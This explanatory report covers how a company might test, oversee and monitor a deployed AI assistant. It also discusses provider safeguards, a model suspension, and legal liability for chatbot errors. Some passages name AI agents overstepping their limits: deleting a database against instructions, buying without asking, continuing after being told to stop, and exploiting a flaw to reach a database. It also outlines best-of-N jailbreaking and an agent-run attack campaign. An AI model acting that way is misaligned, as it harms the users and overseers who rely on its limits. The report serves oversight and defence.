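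Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measurements could have exposed both weaknesses before release. Testers could have reworded the instruction not to delete the database and checked whether the agent still obeyed, or counted how often Operator completed a purchase without asking. They make the same argument about a New York City chatbot that told businesses they could do things that were against the law. Testers could have asked it the same question repeatedly and compared its answers with its confidence. (Who must pay for wrong answers like these is a legal question.)

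This is plausible but easier to argue in hindsight, because the test would have to include the right situation and run it often enough. If an agent does something disastrous once in 1,000 tasks, five runs of 26 tasks (130 attempts) have about a 12% chance of showing it even once (1 − 0.999<sup>130</sup>). In the bank's 100,000 conversations a month, it would happen about 100 times.

A review of the field, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. For systems that act on the outside world, it adds *recoverability* and *governability* to the four dimensions, broadly whether people can undo the damage and keep the agent under control. It also recommends examining everything an agent did during a task, since a correct final answer can hide a dangerous step. A company can improve recoverability without improving the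 model. For example, it can keep tested backups so that a deleted database can be restored. The narrow permissions that limit data leaks can also stop an agent from deleting records.

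## How can a company test whether a system is reliable enough for a particular task?

The bank can't tell from someone else's benchmark whether its assistant is good enough to decide refunds. It has to test the assistant and the staff who check its work together, on its own cases. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe such a procedure, called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), in *READY or Not*. They work for Scale AI, which sells evaluation services, so they benefit if companies conclude that such tests are necessary. But a company could follow the procedure without Scale's help.

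### Choosing an oversight policy

Suppose the bank wants the assistant to decide requests to refund a late fee. It would take these steps:

1. Define success for this one job. A decision might count as a success only if the outcome and the amount are right and the assistant used only that customer's records.
2. Collect representative past requests, have experienced staff settle the right answers, and run the assistant on all of them.
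3. Set half of the requests aside at random. Use the other half to compare *oversight policies*, which are rules that decide which outputs or actions a person must check, and choose the cheapest one that meets the bank's reliability target.
4. Freeze that policy.
5. Test it on the requests set aside.

A bank that tries many policies on the same requests will probably find one that looks good by luck, so it needs to freeze its chosen policy and test it on unseen cases. If the policy fails, the bank has to collect new cases before testing an adjusted version.

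In symbols, the bank chooses

π* = arg min *C*(π), subject to *R*(π) ≥ *Y*,

where π is a policy, *C*(π) is its expected cost per case, *R*(π) is the share of cases that the assistant and the staff together get right, and *Y* is the target. In words, the bank takes the cheapest of the policies that get enough cases right. If no policy does, it should not use the assistant for this job on those terms.

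One simple policy relies on the assistant's stated confidence. The software accepts a decision if the confidence reaches a threshold and sends it to a person otherwise. If the software accepts a share *c* of cases, a share *a* of those are right, and reviewers get a share *h* of the remaining cases right, then

*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*.

A higher threshold sends more cases to staff, which costs more but usually leaves fewer errors among the decisions that nobody checks.

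How much the bank gains from human review depends on which cases its staff see. Suppose the assistant gets 200 of 1,000 requests wrong and the staff have time to review 200. If they pick requests at random, they will find and correct about 40 errors, leaving 160, so 84% of the final decisions will be right. If they use the confidence scores to choose and find 150 of the errors, only 50 will remain, and 95% of the decisions will be right with the same number of reviews.

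Both figures assume that reviewers correct every error they see and never change a right answer to a wrong one. If they corrected only 70% of the errors they saw, the figures would fall to 82.8% and 90.5%. Reaching 95% also requires confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones, and in the Princeton customer-service tests most models' scores did this no better than chance. The bank should therefore check its own assistant's scores before relying on them to do better than random review.

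### Sixteen systems and 750 patient records

Chatrath and colleagues tried the procedure on a medical audit. In a typical case, an agent had to decide from an intensive-care patient's record whether the patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It could answer yes or no, or say that the data were missing or the case was medically ambiguous, and it had to state its confidence. They ran 16 systems on 750 cases, using 375 to choose each system's policy and 375 to test it. The target accuracy was 76%.

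| System | Accuracy without review | Cases sent to review | Estimated accuracy with review | 95% lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

(The accuracy without review comes from the cases used to choose the policies, and the other figures from the unseen cases.)

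GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review because its confidence predicted its errors less well. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (correlation −0.12), so a buyer can't tell from an accuracy leaderboard how much human review a system will need. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the comparison is more useful as an illustration than as buying advice.

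A system qualified only if the lower limit of its estimated accuracy reached the target. GLM-5.2 failed because its estimate of 76.2% was too close to the 76% target for a test of this size to show that it had met it. To make such failures rarer, the researchers had required each policy to reach 81% on the cases used to choose it. Across a range of targets, 95% of policies passed on the unseen cases with this margin, compared with 46% without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, which left few possible thresholds, and it met the target only by sending every case to a person.

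A target of 76% is modest, since it allows almost one wrong answer in four and the best systems nearly reached it without review. At a target of 85%, every system needed review of more than 90% of cases. If clinicians had chosen cases at random, they would have had to review about 48% of them for either GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 5 to reach the 81% required during selection. Using confidence scores to choose cases therefore saved a fair amount of work for Sonnet 5 and rather less for GPT-5.4.

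Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the escalated cases right, but no clinician actually reviewed them. This assumption made 90% the highest accuracy any policy could reach. When they assumed 80% instead, the share of cases sent for review rose to 68.8% for GPT-5.4 and 41.6% for Sonnet 5, and nine of the 16 systems met the target only by sending every case to a person. They also used the same figure for every policy, though they acknowledged that the cases a policy sends to people may be harder than average.

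### How well people catch AI errors

Of the 86 deployed agent systems that Pan and colleagues studied, 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). Recent experiments suggest that a company should not assume its human reviewers are right 90% of the time.

In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the doctors, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who got error-free suggestions. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI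 Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

People catch visible errors much more easily than hidden ones. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent. Participants readily noticed when the agent's code visibly failed, but they often missed defects in code that passed the available checks, even though they were highly confident. Many ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem. At the bank, a polite reply with the wrong refund amount would be a hidden error.

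The design of the reviewers' job also affects how often they correct the AI. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for carbon emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants sceptical of AI caught more errors, and bonuses for good performance made no consistent difference. Participants made fewer corrections when a correction took extra work, so the bank should make it as easy for staff to reject a decision as to approve it.

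Better displays do not always make people more accurate when they check an AI's work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and became more confident, but the interface had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports better results from a trial of 72 doctors. Some were shown ChatGPT's average accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each suggestion, based on the judgement of three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings may have helped by pointing to the suggestions that deserved suspicion, but the trial tested both aids together, so it cannot separate their effects.

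Some reviewers are good at catching AI errors. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI-drafted notes found one that recorded procedures nobody had performed. Five of the six doctors who worked on that note removed the false entry, and only the least experienced left it in. But one error is far too few to estimate how often reviewers catch mistakes.

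Replacing human reviewers with AI would not necessarily solve the problem. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI model check the figures in short AI-written briefs against company filings. When he told the model the drafts' true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When he told it the rate was a tenth of that, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs.

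*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on human oversight uses artificial checking tasks, so the bank should measure its own reviewers. It could slip 50 requests with known answers into their normal queue. If they got 45 right, their estimated accuracy would be 90%, with a 95% lower confidence limit of about 80%. Chatrath and colleagues recommend using the lower limit in the calculation.

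Even a perfect reviewer can't stop an action that the agent has already taken. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of reported incidents, describes agents that completed consequential actions before anyone could react, or without pausing for approval. A reviewer therefore has to approve actions that the bank can't reverse, such as emailing a customer's records, before the agent takes them.

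### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the bank tests *n* independent cases and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

With 300 clean cases, the bank can say the failure rate is probably below 1%. To say it is probably below 0.1%, the bank needs about 3,000 clean cases. One failure among those 3,000 would raise the upper limit to about 0.16%, and the bank would then need roughly 4,700 cases in total, with no further failures, to bring the limit back to 0.1%.

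To show that the assistant fails less than once in the bank's 100,000 monthly conversations, the bank would need about 300,000 cases without a failure, which means checking every conversation for three months.

The right number depends on what an error costs. Lijo uses a simple model to calculate when checking stops being worthwhile. If it takes five minutes on average to find an error that is there, ten minutes to fix it, and 600 minutes to deal with one that slips through, the break-even error rate is

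5 / (600 − 10) ≈ 0.85%.

A company would need 352 clean drafts to show that the true error rate is below this break-even rate. If a mistake took only an hour to fix, the break-even rate would be 10%, and about 29 clean drafts would be enough.

### What weakens the evidence

These calculations assume that the cases are independent and resemble future work. Running 300 requests ten times each does not give the bank 3,000 independent cases, because if the assistant misinterprets a request once, it may do so every time. Three thousand requests from one week may also share a condition that later changes, such as the fee table being correct.

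Rare, severe failures are harder to test for, because a success rate gives them no extra weight. Chatrath and colleagues let a company add a limit on losses in the worst cases, but a limit on the worst 1% would rest on about four of their 375 test cases. The bank could instead write hundreds of test cases about payments to new accounts. These would show how the assistant handles those payments, but not how often they arise. Testers will also miss situations they haven't thought of. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and that reliable test coverage costs more than most deployers can afford.

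The bank's customers and products will also change. A test built from last year's requests might not include questions about a new type of account, or requests from thousands of customers who miss a payment on the same day because the bank's app is down.

An update to the model can invalidate the result completely, because the evidence belongs to the version that the bank tested. How much work the bank must repeat depends on what has changed:

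- If only the target, the cost of staff time or the assumed skill of the reviewers changes, the bank can recalculate the policy from its saved results.
- If it changes its definition of success, it can rescore the old runs, provided that the records contain everything the new definition requires.
- If the model, its instructions, its tools or the mix of customers changes materially, it has to run the system again.

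After a model update, the count of clean cases therefore starts again from zero. The bank can save most of the preparation by reusing its old requests and answers, unless its programmers have been using them to improve the assistant's instructions, in which case the requests are no longer unseen.

### Monitoring after launch

Because a test before launch can't cover all this, the bank has to keep measuring afterwards. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from CAISI also known as NIST AI 800-4, drew on three workshops and 87 papers to survey how organisations do this. They sort monitoring into six categories, which the bank might apply as follows:

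| Category | What the bank could measure |
|---|---|
| Functionality | How many refund decisions are wrong |
| Operations | Outages and slow replies |
| Human factors | Whether customers understand the replies |
| Security | Attempts to plant instructions in emails |
| Compliance | Whether decisions follow consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether some groups of customers get refusals more often |

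The report describes problems more than solutions. Workshop participants complained that there were no standards to monitor against, and often no clear guidance on what to measure or what to do about an anomaly. When NIST (2026) released the report on 9 March, it listed how often to monitor and how to balance automated and human checks as open questions. The bank will have to set its own rules. For example, it could stop automatic refunds if more than 2% of checked decisions are wrong, and repeat the full test whenever the model changes.

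To apply such a rule, the bank must know which decisions were wrong. It had an answer key during the test, but for live requests the right answers are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", in the words of a paper that Rao and colleagues quote. Complaints are a poor substitute, because customers may complain if they are wrongly refused a refund but probably won't if they are wrongly given one.

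Bank staff could check a random sample of the decisions that the software accepted without review. Checking only the low-confidence cases would miss high-confidence errors. If staff checked 300 accepted decisions a month and found no errors, the error rate among all decisions accepted that month would probably be below 1%.

A company can notice some warning signs without knowing the correct answers. If the share of requests that the assistant approves jumps from 40% to 60% overnight, something has changed, but it could be the customers, the fee table or the model. Rao and colleagues call gradual change of this kind "drift" and report that practitioners find it hard to detect.

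Monitoring can also conflict with privacy, because staff can only check conversations that have been stored. A bank that pays for zero data retention at its provider would have to store the sampled conversations itself, then protect and eventually delete them.

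## What do safeguards against catastrophic misuse cost business customers?

A provider that monitors for catastrophic misuse faces the same conflict between monitoring and privacy as a bank that checks its assistant's decisions. Anthropic chose monitoring when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Business customers had to give up zero data retention to use the model, and some complained that its filters blocked legitimate requests. Three days after the launch, customers lost access to the model for about 19 days.

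### Thirty days of stored conversations

Anthropic did not normally store the prompts and outputs of customers with zero-retention terms, but it made an exception for Fable 5 and kept both for 30 days. This 30-day rule, set out in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, applies on every platform that offers the company's most capable models, and it now also covers Fable 5.2. Customers without zero-retention terms saw no change.

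Anthropic's reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets past the filters. If each variation had an independent 0.5% chance of success (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of 500 would succeed is 92%. A filter that checks each request separately can't detect that the same account has already made 400 similar attempts. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives a similar example from OpenAI, in which requests look like ordinary research one at a time but like an attempted cyberattack when read together.

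Anthropic let customers limit what they gave up by turning on retention for one workspace and keeping zero retention in the others. The bank could therefore have used Fable 5 for programming and a different model for its own customers' letters, but it would then have done its most sensitive work without Anthropic's best model.

Two days after the launch, TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) reported that Microsoft had limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the retention rule. Privacy may not have been Microsoft's only motive, because the company was also reportedly cancelling licences for Anthropic's coding tool and moving its engineers to its own GitHub Copilot. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests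 models on questions it keeps secret, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the questions.

In its August risk report, Anthropic predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule, and said it could hurt its business if rivals did not adopt something similar. The rule would also do little for safety if customers or attackers moved to an equally capable model with less monitoring.

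### Legitimate requests that look dangerous

Fable 5's classifiers diverted some requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker Claude model, so customers still got an answer, but from a model they had not chosen. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that many users had complained that the safeguards were "overly broad". It cites the complaints as evidence of how strong the safeguards were, and does not give the share of requests affected.

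Even an accurate classifier will flag mostly legitimate requests if malicious ones are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier flags 99% of malicious requests and 1% of legitimate ones. Out of a million requests, it would flag 99 malicious ones and 9,999 legitimate ones, so about 99% of flagged requests would be legitimate. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would still leave about ten legitimate requests flagged for every malicious one. A developer may reasonably accept these false alarms if a malicious request could lead to a large attack, even though they burden innocent customers.

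They don't bear it equally. Questions about overdraft fees should rarely trigger a cybersecurity filter, whereas the bank's fraud team might ask every day how a piece of malware steals passwords. Diverted requests also weaken the bank's own tests, because the results for Fable 5 don't apply to the older model. If a share *s* of requests goes to the older model, then

overall accuracy = (1 − *s*) × accuracy of the chosen model + *s* × accuracy of the older model.

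If the bank's usual model were 95% accurate and the model handling diverted requests were 85% accurate, diverting 2% of requests would reduce the bank's overall accuracy only to 94.8%. For a fraud team with 40% of its requests diverted, accuracy would fall to 91%. The bank should therefore ask whether the provider records which model produced each answer, and should count diversions separately for each team.

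Anthropic kept the same two-product arrangement for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. A security firm or biomedical laboratory whose work triggers the filters can apply for the matching version of Mythos, but it has to pass the vetting first. A company whose questions trigger them only occasionally, such as the bank, may find it easier to send those questions to another provider's model.

### Nineteen days without the model

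On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the American government requiring it to stop foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure that it complied, presumably because it had no quick way to check users' nationalities. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown.

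This account of the government's reasons is Anthropic's. The letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and said the technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

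Before the launch, the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic expected narrow jailbreaks to exist, and relied on monitoring, including the 30-day records, to catch people who used them.

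The dispute was therefore about whether a narrow jailbreak is enough to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic argued that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Officials could reply that a narrow jailbreak may be the first sign of a broader one, and that they can't always publish what they know. Outsiders can see that the process gave customers no warning, but they can't judge whether the directive was justified without the government's evidence.

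The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. Its other models had stayed available. A bank that depended on Fable 5 alone would have had to find another way to handle about 63,000 of its 100,000 monthly conversations. At five minutes each, those conversations would take nearly 5,300 hours, enough work for 35 extra people working eight hours a day, including weekends.

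*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, suggests that AI developers and their customers consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. The bank could check its employees, but it would find it much harder to check everyone who opens a chat on its website. Such checks would not have kept the assistant running in June, because Anthropic had disabled the model for American users too.

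### What monitoring does for the customer

Monitoring also protects the companies whose privacy it reduces. Anthropic says that some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers. If a thief copied the bank's access key, the provider would see the thief's requests as coming from the bank's account and bill the bank for them. Each request might look like ordinary programming, but a record of earlier use would make it easier to notice that an account normally used to answer questions about mortgages was now being used to probe another company's network. The bank might notice a sudden increase in its bill, but a careful thief could avoid one by keeping the number of requests low.

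Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation, covered in Anthropic's September threat report, that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The case supports Anthropic's claim that serious attacks can extend across sessions, but it doesn't show how many attacks the 30-day records have stopped. Anthropic gave no count when it defended the rule in September.

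The same monitoring can catch a company's own agent doing something it shouldn't, such as exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. OpenAI's example is an agent that keeps working after its user has told it to stop. A bank would want to know if its agent did either, even without an outside attack.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information over time, so someone has to keep a record. OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded by moving that record to the customer.

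### Moving the record to the customer

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August. It began a phased launch for API customers on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide by the consultancy Convective. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards together with Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and opened a public beta of the safeguards in November.

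Anthropic says it worked on the design with more than 100 customers. They included eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest American banks. Its president, Scott DePasquale, listed the questions they had to settle, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports: who holds the data and the keys, what the automated review can see, and when a person may look. The two companies' answers are similar:

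| Question | Fable 5's original rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Zero retention with Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text? | Anthropic, or in some cases the cloud company selling the model | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| What goes into storage? | All prompts and outputs, for 30 days | Prompts and outputs | Exchanges that a classifier flags or a sampling rule selects, for 30 days |
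| Who controls the keys? | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer, if it turns on this option |
| What can the provider's staff see? | Flagged text, through a logged process | No prompts or outputs | The category and severity of an alert |
| Who investigates an alert? | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |

The column for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards applies to a customer that turns on all three main parts, each of which is optional: customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. A bank that chose only customer-owned storage should ask whether Anthropic's staff could still review flagged text.

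Anthropic says neither it nor the cloud company keeps a copy of the bank's text after transferring it to the bank's storage. Automated software then examines a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. If the software finds any, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or outputs. The bank's security staff collect the case and can compare it with the stored text.

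Buying through a cloud company changes who runs the software. Pogorelec reports that on Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data stays within its systems. Support for Microsoft's cloud was still to come in late November.

OpenAI's system stores less. It saves only flagged or sampled exchanges, which it encrypts and writes to the customer's storage, while OpenAI keeps an index and each record's location. The customer must not set its storage to delete the records before the 30 days are up. A bank with "zero" retention may therefore have to store and protect a month of sensitive records.

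OpenAI's monitoring software can read business customers' text even when it is encrypted under their own keys, because it has their permission to unlock it. OpenAI's key-management service uses two layers of keys. One key encrypts the content, and a master key in the customer's own system encrypts that key. Software needs the customer's system to unlock the first key before it can read anything. This makes it much harder for an employee or a thief to read stored text without the customer's permission.

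### Who gets the extra work

Many regulated companies wanted to review alerts themselves. Anthropic says that some of them work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and already have staff trained and cleared to read it. A small firm may have no such staff. Gogia says that zero retention moves the work of investigating an incident to the customer. If real attacks are rare, most alerts could be false alarms, and the customer would still have to check each one.

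Anthropic charges nothing for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfer. The system doesn't change the model's behaviour, so it doesn't help a fraud team whose questions trigger the filters.

Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* warns that applying for the new system does not guarantee access. Anthropic promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the system was ready. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June retention rule still applies to subscribers outside the enterprise plans, so the companies with the most bargaining power got relief first.

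OpenAI presented Private Safety Processing as a way to keep offering zero retention, but it has reserved the right to withdraw zero retention for a model and store customers' content, which would be closer to Anthropic's June rule. Under this arrangement, called Private Retention, OpenAI can keep the content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. Its staff may not read the logs unless the law requires it. A bank that chose OpenAI to avoid retention should read that clause before it signs.

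### What the two companies have not explained

The technical white paper that OpenAI had promised for September has an appendix on Private Retention, according to the company's documentation. Anthropic has published a white paper on the privacy controls for its original 30-day rule, according to the June version of the policy.

The bank would need a false-alarm rate to estimate how many people to assign to alerts, but neither company's announcement gives one. It's also unclear how long customers must keep records under Anthropic's system. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* predicted that the 30-day requirement would remain, but The Stack reported at launch that customers would store the data under their own retention policies.

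Gogia thinks the design is feasible and that verification is the hard part. A customer can inspect its own storage, but it can't easily confirm that the provider's software sends back only a category and a severity. OpenAI proposes to address this with *confidential computing*, in which isolated hardware protects data even while a program is using it. The hardware produces signed evidence of which software it is running, a process called attestation, and the customer checks this evidence before sending any data.

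OpenAI announced a product built on this idea, Private Inference, in September. It began testing the product with a small group of customers on 25 November, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026). The product was still an early version without a public price, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the open problems. Updates are awkward because a customer that has verified one version of the software must also verify the next.

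### Planning for a model to disappear

Better privacy would not have kept Fable 5 running in June, so a company also needs a plan for losing a model. The best fallback depends on what has gone wrong:

- **Another model from the same provider.** This would have worked in June, because Anthropic's other models stayed available. It would not help if the provider's whole service failed.
- **The same model through another cloud company.** This could help if one cloud failed, but not after an order like June's, when Anthropic disabled the model for all its customers.
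- **A model from another provider.** This covers more kinds of failure, but the bank needs a second contract, a second privacy review and a separate set of tests.
- **Staff.** People can keep the most urgent work going if the bank has decided in advance which requests can wait.

A fallback model needs its own oversight policy even if it is as accurate as the main model. In the medical audit described earlier, a hospital that switched from Sonnet 5 to GPT-5.4 would have needed about a third more human review. The bank could send 5% of its normal traffic, about 5,000 conversations a month, to the fallback to check that it works and measure how much staff time it needs. During an emergency, the bank could let the fallback answer questions but not move money or change addresses.

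Planned replacements are more common than sudden suspensions. Fable 5.1 arrived 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 followed 69 days later. If the bank checked 300 decisions a month, it would need ten months to collect the 3,000 cases without a failure that support a claimed failure rate below 0.1%. A bank that moved to every new version would never collect that many cases on one version through monitoring alone.

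The bank doesn't have to switch each time a new model is released. Anthropic continued to offer Fable 5 after launching Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's documentation still lists versions of GPT-4.1 and o3 from April 2025 for some uses. These versions have dates in their names, so a customer can request the one it has tested instead of the newest. If the bank stayed on an older version, it would keep its test evidence but miss improvements, including better resistance to attacks.

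The provider will eventually retire the old version, so the bank should ask for a minimum notice period in writing and compare it with the time a full retest takes. If the bank needs six weeks to rerun its tests and correct its instructions, 30 days' notice is too short. Providers can retire features as well as models. OpenAI shut down its interface for generating videos on 24 September 2026, and according to its documentation, the download period it previously described does not guarantee access after the shutdown. Customers who store files in such a service need to copy them before it closes.

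## Who is legally responsible when a deployed system causes harm?

A bank that keeps its assistant running through suspensions and retirements is still responsible for what the assistant tells people. Suppose a customer asks whether she can pay off her mortgage early without a charge. The assistant says yes, she pays it off with her savings, and the bank then charges her $3,000 for early repayment.

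She could sue the bank, the model's provider or both. Apart from her mortgage contract, she has four main legal routes. The details vary between countries and American states, but broadly:

| Route | What a claimant has to prove | How it fits the mortgage customer |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed her a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and so caused her harm | Difficult, because courts often reject claims for lost money alone |
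| Negligent misrepresentation | The defendant owed her a duty and carelessly told her something untrue, and she reasonably relied on it to her cost | The best fit, at least against the bank |
| Discrimination | The defendant treated her worse because of a protected trait, or its practice disadvantaged a protected group | One wrong answer proves neither |
| Product liability | A defective product caused a kind of damage that the law covers | In the EU, the law does not cover a purely financial loss |

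### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known decision on a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. In fact, the airline did not give the discount after travel, as a page linked in the reply correctly stated.

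Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for a refund within days. Air Canada refused, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss. The tribunal found all five proved. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

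With the discount, the flights would have cost C$979.48, so the damages were

1,630.36 − 979.48 = C$650.88.

Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The mortgage customer would have a good case by the same reasoning, if she acted because of the answer. If she was selling the house and had to repay the mortgage anyway, the wrong answer cost her nothing.

*Moffatt* is well known, but it has limited weight as a precedent. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision and that courts do not have to follow it. Air Canada also defended the case poorly, giving no information about the nature of its chatbot and failing to produce the contract terms it relied on. A bank with records of careful testing might do better, because the decision does not settle how much care is enough.

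### What counts as reasonable care

One way to judge care is to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in 1947. If a precaution costs *B*, and omitting it creates a probability *P* of a loss *L*, the omission is careless when

*B* < *P* × *L*.

In the earlier made-up example, the bank's assistant caused $100,000 of losses a month. Suppose a daily check of the fee table would cost $3,000 a month and prevent a quarter of those losses. Skipping the check would save the bank $3,000 a month but allow $25,000 of losses, mostly to its customers, so a court could easily call the bank careless.

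Proving that other banks also skip the check would not help the bank much. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but the court still found the owner at fault because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo.

The customer would find it harder to sue the model's provider. She has had no dealings with it, she has lost only money, and the error may have come from the bank's fee table. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025. The court reasoned that, given ChatGPT's warnings and the journalist's own doubts, a reasonable reader would not have taken the statement as fact.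 It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless or that he had suffered any loss.

A bank should not expect the same warnings to give it as much protection, because the mortgage customer asked the bank about its own charges, while the journalist asked a general chatbot about somebody else's lawsuit.

In California, neither the bank nor the provider could use a version of Air Canada's argument by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system. A defendant can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that someone else shares the fault, so a claimant still has to prove her case.

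### Mobley v. Workday and the software vendor

A company can break discrimination law without being careless. In an American *disparate-impact* claim, the claimant shows that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, such as older people, and the defendant must then justify it. The wrong mortgage answer would support such a claim only as part of a pattern, for example if the assistant made more mistakes with customers of a particular national origin because of how they wrote English.

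*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, concerns whether a vendor of recruitment software is liable for discriminatory screening. Derek Mobley and other job applicants allege that Workday's AI tools disproportionately screened out people because of race, age and disability. Workday says that the employers made the decisions.

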